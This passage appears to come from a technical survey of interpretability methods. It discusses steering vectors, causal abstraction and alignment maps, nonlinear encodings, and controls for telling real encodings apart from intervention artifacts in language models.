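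McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stays on topic after a restart. They gave the steered model an on-topic opening as long as its own correction. Its continuation scored 30.4 for relevance, compared with 8.7 with no opening. The model's own corrections scored 54.5, and the researchers interpret the gap as resistance that the recent text doesn't fully explain. But they took those corrections from episodes in which the model had recovered, so a high score is partly guaranteed.

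Some evidence suggests an internal contribution. Switching off 26 sparse autoencoder features associated with self-correction reduced the share of answers with restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, and switching off random features caused no such drop.

Recovery resembles self-repair, except that it works through the text the model writes as well as through later layers. It occurred in 3.8 percent of answers, which is too rare to explain most differences in the steering strength required, though McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts and would have missed less obvious corrections. Instructing the model to get back on track if it drifted raised the restart rate to 31.7 percent, so the strength required can also depend on the prompt. Measuring the logits of the first answer token avoids this problem, because the model hasn't yet written anything it could correct.

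## Nonlinear encodings and the complexity of the alignment map

Removing a subspace, copying a direction and adding a fixed vector are all linear edits. When they fail, the network may encode the information nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable, layer or vector. How complicated an edit has to be before it works is an unreliable measure of how complicated the encoding is, because sufficiently complicated edits can succeed even in networks that have learned nothing.

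### Choosing the wrong variable

The transformer trained on Othello games shows how much the complexity of the alignment map can depend on the choice of variable. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) used nonlinear classifiers both to read the board from the network's state and to edit it. They adjusted the state by gradient descent until the classifiers output the desired board, and the network then predicted moves that fit the edited board.

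Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler way to edit a square. They labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which let them make the edit by pushing the state along one direction.

A toy example shows why the choice of label matters. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The state is (m, t), and the piece is black when m × t = 1. Turning a black piece white requires adding (−2, 0) on black's turn and (2, 0) on white's, so no fixed vector works for both, but adding (−2, 0) always turns "mine" into "yours". The edit looks nonlinear only because the researcher labeled the piece by color, since the network is the same under either label.

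### Onions and circles

Some networks seem to need a nonlinear edit. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these networks add up one vector per symbol, where the vector's direction encodes the symbol's identity and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues called this an "onion" representation.

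Suppose A points along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence ABA is then (1.01, 0.1), and BBB is (0, 1.11). Copying only the first symbol of BBB into ABA should give BBA, which is (0.01, 1.1). Copying only the first entry of the vector gives (0, 0.1), which has no first symbol, and copying both entries gives BBB. Adding (−1, 1) to ABA does give BBA, but we have to know already that the first symbol is A. Finding that out means reading the largest layer first, subtracting it and moving on to the next, which no linear readout can do.

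Circles are a less clear case. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. Some researchers count this as a nonlinear encoding, while Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such features as linear but irreducibly multidimensional. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about editing. If months lie 30 degrees apart with January at (1, 0), then April is at (0, 1), and the vector from January to April is (−1, 1). Adding that vector to July, at (−1, 0), gives (−2, 1), which is closest to June, not October. So no fixed vector moves every month forward by three. But copying both coordinates from an October prompt, which is a linear edit, changes any month to October.

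The shape of a code also doesn't show how the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although a circular code for months suggests that a model adds months by rotating around the circle.

As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly. Most of the studies they list tested only for linear encodings, so the lack of a known nonlinear example is limited evidence that models encode variables linearly.

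### What a failed steering vector can reveal

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa used the logit lens to try to predict when linear steering would fail. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the state at an earlier layer. Billa measured how often the correct next token ranked first, which we can call output readability. The steering vector was the average state for prompts with a target answer minus the average for the other prompts. Success was the rise in the target's probability when Billa added the vector to the states for the other prompts.

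This predictor had a correlation of only 0.18 with steering success on tasks of mixed formats. Billa then built families of prompts with the same templates and two equally common answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". The correlations were much higher across 24 of these families (23 in some models).

| Model | All families | Families with peak readability above 10% |
|---|---|---|
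| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 families) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14) |

Families near zero on both measures account for part of the relationship in the first column, as Billa acknowledges. Without them, the relationship stays strong in three models but is much weaker in the other two, where few families remain.

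Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct each state before the output step, and used its score and the output readability score to define three regimes. If both scores are low, the model doesn't yet represent the concept and no steering method can work. If both are high, steering with a difference between averages should work well. In the middle regime, only the nonlinear score is high, and Billa concludes that the model encodes the concept nonlinearly.

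The first and last regimes are plausible, but the middle one doesn't follow from the measurements. Suppose a state has two entries. The first holds the concept, and the output step reads only the second. Output readability is then zero, even though a single direction holds the concept perfectly. The nonlinear network can still score 100 percent by copying the first entry into the second, which is a linear operation. The gap between the scores therefore reflects poor alignment with the output step as well as any nonlinearity.

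Billa's own results suggest that alignment explains some of the gap. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear network was always right at its best layer, while output readability peaked at 28 percent. A tuned lens, which applies a learned linear correction before the output step, raised readability at layer 22 from 26 to 70 percent. Across tasks, it made concepts readable two to five layers earlier. Billa attributes the remaining gap to nonlinear encoding, but a tuned lens learns one correction per layer from general text, so it could easily miss a direction that matters for only one concept.

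Billa also reports that ordinary linear probes were over 93 percent accurate at every layer, including layers where steering had no effect. This is very weak evidence of a linear code in the middle regime if the probes had to separate prompts with the target answer from the rest, as Billa's description suggests, because the classes were very uneven. In the sequence task, only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always guessed "not the target" would be right 98 percent of the time. A better test would train a linear correction and a nonlinear one on the same prompts, with the same goal, and compare them.

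Steering can also fail at an early layer for reasons unrelated to the encoding. Later attention heads might retrieve the answer again from earlier tokens and outweigh the edit. Billa steered Gemma-2-2B toward Paris on prompts about London. Steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris", while the same method at layer 13 changed nothing. A practitioner can use this result to choose a layer, but it doesn't show how layer 13 encodes the city.

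High readability also does not guarantee successful steering. For "even" and "odd", output readability reached 27 percent, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. The steering vector promoted over 13,000 other tokens more strongly than "odd".

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction offers a more direct test, because the researcher specifies both the variable and the kind of edit in advance. One simple model of two-digit addition, for example, adds the ones digits, sets a variable called CARRY to 1 if that sum is above 9 and to 0 otherwise, then adds CARRY to the sum of the tens digits.

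1. Run the simple model on a base input, 27 + 64. The ones digits add up to 11, so CARRY is 1. The tens digits add up to 8, and the answer is 91.
2. Run it on a source input, 18 + 11. The ones digits add up to 9, so CARRY is 0.
3. Rerun the base input with CARRY set to 0. The tens digit stays at 8, and the answer becomes 81.
4. Run the network on the same two inputs and save its states, h_base and h_source.
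5. Apply the alignment map φ, which turns each state into an equally long list of new values, one or more of which stand for CARRY.
6. Replace the CARRY values in φ(h_base) with those in φ(h_source), apply the inverse map φ⁻¹, and let the network finish the base run.

If the network now answers 81, the two interventions match, and the pair counts toward the interchange intervention accuracy. This score depends on which pairs are chosen. If the base and source have the same carry in half the pairs, a network that adds correctly would score at least 50 percent even if the edit did nothing. If the base and source are always the same input, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note.

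The choice of map φ assumes something about how the variable is encoded. If φ leaves the state unchanged, the variable has to occupy particular neurons. A rotation, as in distributed alignment search, lets the variable lie along any direction. A nonlinear φ also allows codes like the earlier product code, in which two units each hold 1 or −1 and their product is the bit s.

For that code, one useful map is

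φ(u₁, u₂) = (u₁u₂, u₂).

The map's first output is s. To undo the map, we multiply the two outputs to recover u₁. Suppose the base state is (1, 1) and the source state is (1, −1). The map turns them into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Copying the first value from the source gives (−1, 1), and undoing the map gives the state (−1, 1), whose product is −1. The edit flips the bit and leaves the network in a state that an ordinary input could produce, which the fixed steering vector for this code could not do.

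### Any algorithm can fit

The freedom that makes this edit possible can also make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can achieve a perfect match with any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
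- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Addition illustrates the idea behind the proof. Because each input has its own state, a flexible enough map can identify the input 27 + 64 from its state and calculate the carry. It can then write the carry into one value and keep a record of the input in the others. After the swap, the values contain "27 + 64" together with a carry of 0. No real input produces that combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any state that leads to 81, such as the one for 80 + 1. The outputs then match perfectly even though the map did the arithmetic.

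The second assumption is well supported, even though many steps inside a transformer can discard information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models give different inputs different states at initialization, and that training preserves this property. They also found no two inputs with the same state in billions of comparisons across six models. Because each state therefore corresponds to only one input, it is almost trivial to say that a state "contains" some property of the input. The third assumption can fail in theory, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can produce all of their possible outputs in practice.

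Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different sizes to test whether a map that is guaranteed to exist can also be found in practice. They first used small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, two of the algorithms they tested matched the network much less well at its third layer. Researchers could easily have drawn a conclusion from this drop about where the network stores whether the objects in each pair are equal. But with nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer.

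They then tried networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The most complex map still reached more than 80 percent accuracy on new inputs. A random network violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so this result suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The test on language models used an algorithm that records the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John, then uses it to choose the answer. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. In the two smallest models, the match got somewhat worse after training. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these models' states had become too alike for the map to distinguish inputs.

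However, no map scored much above 50 percent with one algorithm, which copied the first object into a variable and computed the answer from there. Further tests indicated that the states contained the object but the maps were too small to extract it. In practice, the score therefore depends on what the network encodes, how flexible the map is and how well training went.

### Map complexity as a cost

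One response is to measure intervention difficulty by the complexity of the simplest alignment map that reaches a chosen accuracy, rather than by the number of components or the length of a vector.

The Pythia results look more informative when measured this way. The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight nonlinear layers was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose along with the model's own. The map needed to match the algorithm therefore became simpler as the model learned the task.

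We would expect this if training built a simple, roughly linear code for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The drop in the map complexity needed shows that training changed something relevant to the map, whereas we couldn't distinguish the trained model from a random one by the eight-layer map's accuracy alone.

"Simple" is harder to define. A full rotation of a 2,048-number state is linear but has about 2.1 million adjustable values. The map for the product code is nonlinear, but it has no adjustable values and is much shorter to write down. The onion edit is also nonlinear, but it needs only a direction for each symbol and a size for each position. Ranking every linear map as simpler than every nonlinear one would treat both the product map and the onion edit as more complex than the rotation.

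### The older dispute about probes

Researchers had the same debate about probes. A large probe can learn the task itself, while a small one can miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed the control tasks described earlier as one answer. A probe that scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on random labels is mostly memorizing. A probe that scores 95 and 60 percent is better evidence that the network encodes parts of speech, even though its accuracy on them is lower.

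Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured description length. Imagine sending someone a list of labels when they already have the network's states. We can send the labels directly, or send a probe and then correct its mistakes. The best probe is the one that makes the whole message shortest. With made-up numbers for 1,000 yes-or-no labels:

| What we send | Bits for the probe | Bits for its mistakes | Total |
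|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Small probe | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Large probe | 600 | 50 | 650 |

The large probe makes fewer mistakes, but the small one gives the shorter message.

Both ideas carry over to alignment maps. Matching the same algorithm to a random network serves as a control, which the eight-layer map fails. Description length would penalize the lookup-table map for addition, which needs an entry for each of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, while a single direction for CARRY could cover all of them. But description length also depends on which operations we treat as basic. In the Othello network, "mine" has a short description and "black" needs an extra multiplication, unless we start from color and whose turn it is.

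Sutter and colleagues say that the dispute over probes was never resolved, and I see no reason to expect an easier answer here.

Alignment maps add a further difficulty because they write a new state as well as reading the current one, so a map can learn to write a state that produces the right output. A probe only reads the state, so at worst it learns the labels.

### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a set of allowed maps. They illustrate the problem with two circuits that take two pairs of objects and compute whether both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit checks each pair, then compares the two results. The second checks only the first pair on its own and computes the final answer directly from all four objects.

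A map can still recover the result of the missing check. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", the second pair must differ. Under a map that uses this inference, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, although none of its parts compares the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the choice of maps should depend on what we want the explanation to do, and especially on how well it helps us predict and generalize.

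Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables, but not every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". They rotated the states of pythia-1b, then applied a linear map to only two of the rotated values. Copying one of the resulting values from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man made plural verbs much more likely.

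A small example shows how this can work. Let g be −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and suppose later layers ignore it. Let n be the value that controls the verb, with "are" above zero and "is" below. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. The linear map

φ(g, n) = (g, n − g)

turns the masculine state (−1, −1) into (−1, 0) and the feminine state (1, −1) into (1, −2). Copying the first value from feminine to masculine gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes "are" because the map, not the network, tied gender to number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues name such a match a parasite feature. The dormant pathways described earlier are a special case, but here both directions can be active in ordinary use.

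The researchers found a more worrying example in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. Rotations had failed to find CARRY in this model, but the slightly more flexible linear map succeeded. Removing the two dimensions the map had found only lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and the same carry signal could also be tied to changes in the answer other than 10. Self-repair might hide some of the damage from the removal, as the researchers acknowledge, but together the results are good evidence that the map had built the connection itself rather than finding a carry that rotations had missed.

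So neither result shows how Llama encodes a carry. Llama may encode it nonlinearly, or it may add without a separate carry variable, in which case no faithful map to CARRY exists.

### Requiring the map to generalize

A map that describes the network should also work on inputs outside the map's training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The near-perfect scores had come from tests that reused the training names. New names are therefore a much harder test than new sentences, and they reveal when a map depends on memorized details.

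Parasite features can pass this kind of test. The maps for gender and for the carry both worked on held-out inputs because the directions they connect are general. For example, a map that ties any feminine subject to a plural verb can work on new subjects without memorizing individual ones.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues detected these cases by checking where ordinary states lie in the two-dimensional plane that each map had found. They moved states across the plane and recorded how the output changed. For real subject-verb agreement, states from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

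## Separating encoding from artifacts of the method

To compare how difficult two edits are, a researcher has to hold something equal, usually the length of the change. But changes of equal length can have very different effects. In the toy agreement network, a push of length 3 along d moves the reading by 3, while a push of length 3 on the first unit alone moves it by 1.5.

### Matching the strength of edits

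*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making edits equal. A state's code is the list of feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild it. When the features' directions overlap, several codes can describe the same state. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, the codes (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1) both give (0.6, 0.8). Removing the third feature moves the state by 0.5 under the first code and by 1 under the second.

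Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed set of 12 features that affect whether Llama-3.1-8B continues a sentence with "is" or "are". For each pair of sentences, they took the difference between the two sentences' codes for those features, converted it into a vector and added it to one sentence's states. They did this with the autoencoder's own codes, then with refitted codes that described the states at least as accurately. They rescaled each refitted edit to match the original edit, either in total length or in how much it changed the model's next-token probabilities.

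The original edits switched the answer on 175 of 304 new inputs. Refitted edits of the same total length missed 11 of these switches and added one new switch. Refitted edits with the same effect on the output gave the same answer as the originals on every input.

Matching on output has an advantage because the comparison scores the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also matched the outputs with the two answer words left out. On the 304 inputs, the refitted edits still agreed closely with the originals, missing two switches. But on 40 inputs where the next word should be "himself" or "herself", agreement was worse with this matching than with no rescaling.

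On 24 of the gender inputs, matching the length separately at each token position came closest to the original edit's effect, with an average difference of 0.012 logits, compared with 0.047 for output matching and 0.085 for matching total length. This is probably because the refitted edits pointed almost the same way as the originals but had their length distributed differently over the positions. With so few inputs, the ranking is tentative.

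Two edits can have the same length at every position and still point in different directions. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues built edits that matched the original's length at each position but pointed as little as possible in its direction. These edits gave a different answer from the originals on 77 of 478 inputs. Rescaling them to have the same effect on the output reduced this to 8.

Two interventions can be "equal in size" if they have the same length or the same effect. Researchers can fix either one and compare the other, but they have to say which they fixed. If they equalize the effects, they can't also use those effects as evidence that one encoding is easier to change.

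Direction matters even when the edited state keeps its original length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned states toward various directions without changing their length and recorded the smallest angle that changed a later layer by a set amount. When they measured the change in the output instead, it was up to about 70 times as responsive to some directions as to others. Small turns had little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which the output barely changes until the state crosses the edge of a region. Two edits of equal length can therefore differ greatly in effect just because only one crosses an edge.

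Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of two. In their fitted model, if two directions are equally sensitive and the angles are small, an even mixture needs an angle larger than either direction alone by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p).

Random directions had a p of about 2, which makes the factor 1. Concept directions averaged about 2.3, so a mixture needed roughly 5 percent more. This increase gives some information about which directions the network treats as special, but it is small compared with the 70-fold range in responsiveness.

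### Edits that leave the natural range

An edit can also produce an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying single coordinates from one natural state to another can do this for almost any shape of the natural range. Suppose the states for one class fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disk.

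Repeated patches that each copy one coordinate can build any combination of the coordinates' values. A range that no patch leaves must therefore contain every such combination. If the range is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, patching between some pairs of natural states will produce an unnatural one, though patching between many pairs may not.

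Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods in Llama-family models: adding the difference between two averages, replacing a state with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, and a version of DAS. They measured how far the edited states would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues don't take this to mean that the methods are invalid.

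An intervention that moves activations outside their natural range is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if later layers depend only on the sign of a value, changing it from 5 to 2 may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the model's behavior stays the same.

The harmful cases are those where the edit works through a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active and class B otherwise. Each unit calculates a sum and replaces negative results with zero:

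- unit 1: 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: x₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The class B states, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which switches the network to class A, but only because it activates unit 3, which no natural state does.

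Unit 3 also makes the switch look easier, because it lets any steering coefficient above ⅔ change the class. Without unit 3, the coefficient would have to be above 1, the point at which unit 2 becomes active. The dormant pathways described earlier can lower the measured difficulty in the same way.

An encoding can also look harder to edit than it is if the edited state lands where the network no longer responds. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a steering test on a toy model in which the learned direction was the reverse of the true one, so steering pushed the wrong way. The output step replaced the resulting negative values with zero, and the measured effect was exactly zero even though the feature did affect the output.

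Curved encodings cause a subtler problem. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the state of Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another. When they moved it along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes outranked every day. When they moved it along a curve fitted through the days' average states, the answer passed through the days in order. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the center, where no day stands out.

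Straight-line distance can be a poor measure of how far a state is from producing another answer. For questions about people's ages, Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between a model's states with distances between its outputs. The correlation was 0.999 when they measured along the curve the states lie on, but only 0.36 when they measured in a straight line.

To keep edits closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues added a second loss to the training of DAS. For each patch, they averaged natural states that already had the values the patch was supposed to produce. The loss penalizes the difference between this average, h_avg, and the patched state, h_new:

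L = ½‖h_new − h_avg‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_avg),

where cos is cosine similarity. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

In a small classifier trained on ten classes, using a version of the new loss alone instead of the usual DAS loss cut the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 percent with both losses. The directions found with the new loss also worked better on classes left out of training. Across runs, the distance from natural states explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

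One weakness, as with mean ablation, is that an average of natural states may not be natural itself. In the three-unit example, the average class A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates no units, so the network would assign it to class B. Pulling patches toward such an average could make a sound edit fail. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

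### Networks with a known encoding

The most direct check is to measure intervention difficulty in a network whose encoding is known. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress colors into four or five numbers and reconstruct the colors from them. They pulled the states for red toward the first dimension, using labels for only about 83 of 96,064 examples. In some networks, they also pushed all other colors away from that dimension.

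They then removed the dimension, either by subtracting it from the state as the network ran or by setting its weights to zero. The table shows how much the reconstruction error rose.

| Network | Removal method | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red pulled in | Subtract from the state | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Red pulled in | Zero the weights | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Other colors also pushed out | Subtract from the state | 0.21 | 0.00 |
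| Other colors also pushed out | Zero the weights | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Removing one dimension destroyed red every time, as the design predicts, whether or not that dimension was reserved for red. Only the damage to cyan distinguished the two cases, and only when Fraser and Wielopolski zeroed the weights. The size of the error is also weak evidence about the encoding. Reconstructing red as medium gray gives an error of 0.25, and a random color gives 0.33 on average, so the errors mostly reflect what the network produces when red is missing. The table shows the most selective of 60 networks for each design, and the effects of zeroing weights varied considerably between networks.

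In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 303 million parameters and, in most of its layers, confined what it learned from predicting "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Adding a number to that entry was enough to make the model write about California. The entry also aligned with words they had not assigned to it, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", so the concept stored there was broader than one word.

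Steering can succeed even when the same information is also stored elsewhere. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of a 32-number code and 5 to 9 in the other. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced nearly the same image every time. This is better evidence of localization than successful steering alone.

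*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles human-readable programs into transformer weights, so researchers know which components each program uses. In one compiled model, the automated search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) kept only neurons that the program used.

Compiled models are easy cases, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow the same kind of program. The training penalized a model when patching a component outside the program changed its output. After training, patching clearly separated the program's components from the rest. This is a partly circular test of patching, because the models had been trained to pass it.

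A harder test is to identify the better of two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten InterpBench models and swapped some connections in each known circuit for others. To score a circuit, they replaced all signals from outside it and measured how closely the model's output probabilities matched those of the intact model. They then checked whether the higher-scoring circuit also reproduced more of the intact model's answers on new prompts.

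In comparisons involving the known circuit, the worse circuit sometimes scored higher. Depending on the model, this happened in 0 to 9.3 percent of comparisons when the replacement signals came from other prompts, 0 to 15.6 percent when they were averages, and 0 to 77.2 percent when they were zeros. Both circuits in each pair had the same number of connections, so comparing their sizes couldn't have revealed these mistakes.

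Geng and colleagues then selected 100 wrong rankings from circuits that automated searches had found, and restored some of the intact model's signals. This corrected 96 of the rankings, including 49 of the 50 that had used signals from other prompts. Each of those signals was natural in its own prompt, which suggests that the errors came from combining them, as in the disk example. However, they searched through up to 50 sets of signals per case, so to interpret the 96 percent we would need to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

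### Badly estimated directions

An intervention can also be difficult because the direction was badly estimated. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which they could calculate the correct output after any edit. They fitted one linear probe by ordinary least squares and another by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The least-squares probe read the information more accurately, but steering with it had almost no effect. Its error after steering was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for the ridge probe.

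Measured along the main directions of variation in the data, a probe's weight on each direction is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the penalty. Least squares has λ = 0. Suppose a useful direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10, while a nearly constant direction has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.1 and 100, so the probe points almost entirely along the nearly constant direction. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights become about 0.10 and 0.01.

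Emneby and colleagues found the same problem when they edited people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Copying one person's position along the least-squares direction to another person was no better than doing nothing, while using the ridge direction roughly halved the error. The test itself partly explains this, since people's states differ so little along the least-squares direction that copying a position barely changes anything. But the experiment shows how a concept can look almost impossible to edit when the actual problem is a poor estimate of its direction.

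Ridge regression isn't always the better choice. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction from each half of a set of 100 items. The two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82 when each was computed as a difference between averages, but only 0.29 with ridge regression. Comparing estimates from separate halves is an easy way to detect an unreliable direction before measuring how difficult it is to intervene along it.

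### What remains untested

The tests with known encodings cover only a few cases, mostly ones that place a concept on one dimension or assign program steps to whole components. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did check their measure on a toy model with known features. They found that p was above 2 for the true features and fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features. The synthetic steering test described earlier also had a known direction, but it included no other kind of encoding for comparison. Gupta and colleagues note that their models have too few features to show superposition.

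No one seems to have published a test that builds a single direction, redundant copies and a nonlinear code into otherwise similar networks and checks whether they can be told apart by how difficult they are to intervene on. No such test seems to exist for large language models either, where self-repair could blur the differences.

A weaker test is to change a network in a known way and check whether the difficulty of intervening changes as expected. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained models to use fewer attention connections. The circuits found in these models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Both counts fell, as expected, but the size of the drop depended heavily on whether heads or connections were counted.

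### A procedure for inferring the encoding

Until better tests exist, researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking an artifact for an encoding by planning each study around competing explanations:

1. List the encodings that could produce the behavior, along with ways the method could produce the same cost.
2. Predict the result of each possible measurement under each explanation, and choose measurements for which the predictions differ.
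3. Measure with at least two methods that have different weaknesses, stating what counts as equal strength.
4. Include random edits and whole-state patches as controls.
5. Repeat on new prompts, with enough trials that sampling error can't explain the result.

Suppose a steering vector at one position must have a very large norm to change the verb. The table lists four explanations and what each predicts.

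| Explanation | Estimate the vector from more examples | Copy the whole state at that position |
|---|---|---|
| The vector is badly estimated | Cost falls | Verb changes |
| Other positions hold copies that outvote this one | Cost stays high | Verb stays the same |
| The code at this position is nonlinear | Cost stays high | Verb changes |
| The model strongly prefers the original verb | Cost stays high | Verb changes |

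These two measurements don't distinguish between the last two explanations, but tracking the logits as the push gets longer could. With a strong preference, the gap between the verbs' logits should start large and shrink steadily. With a nonlinear code like the two-unit product, the estimated vector is mostly noise, so it should have no consistent effect.

Using different methods also helps because they can give different answers about the same behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two tasks based on the algebraic groups Q₈ and D₈. Out of 3,584 dimensions, editing one direction was enough to redirect the model's computation in the Q₈ task, and editing two was enough in the D₈ task. Counting directions alone would have made the tasks look almost equally localized. But removing a single attention connection eliminated 94 percent of the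 effect in the Q₈ task, while no single component accounted for more than 24 percent in the D₈ task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly recommends combining patching with ablation, new kinds of prompts and patches of unrelated states.

A random control must disturb the model enough that it could change the behavior under study. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction at all 80 layers changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but preserved the behavior. This result is better evidence than one from a control that leaves the text unchanged.

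Random vectors of the same length can still be too weak a comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding that replacing a state with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the output more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a stricter control, averaging 30 differences between randomly paired natural states. This gives a vector built like a steering vector, but from differences that don't share a concept. If such a vector changes the behavior as easily as the steering vector does, that ease isn't evidence about how the network encodes the concept.
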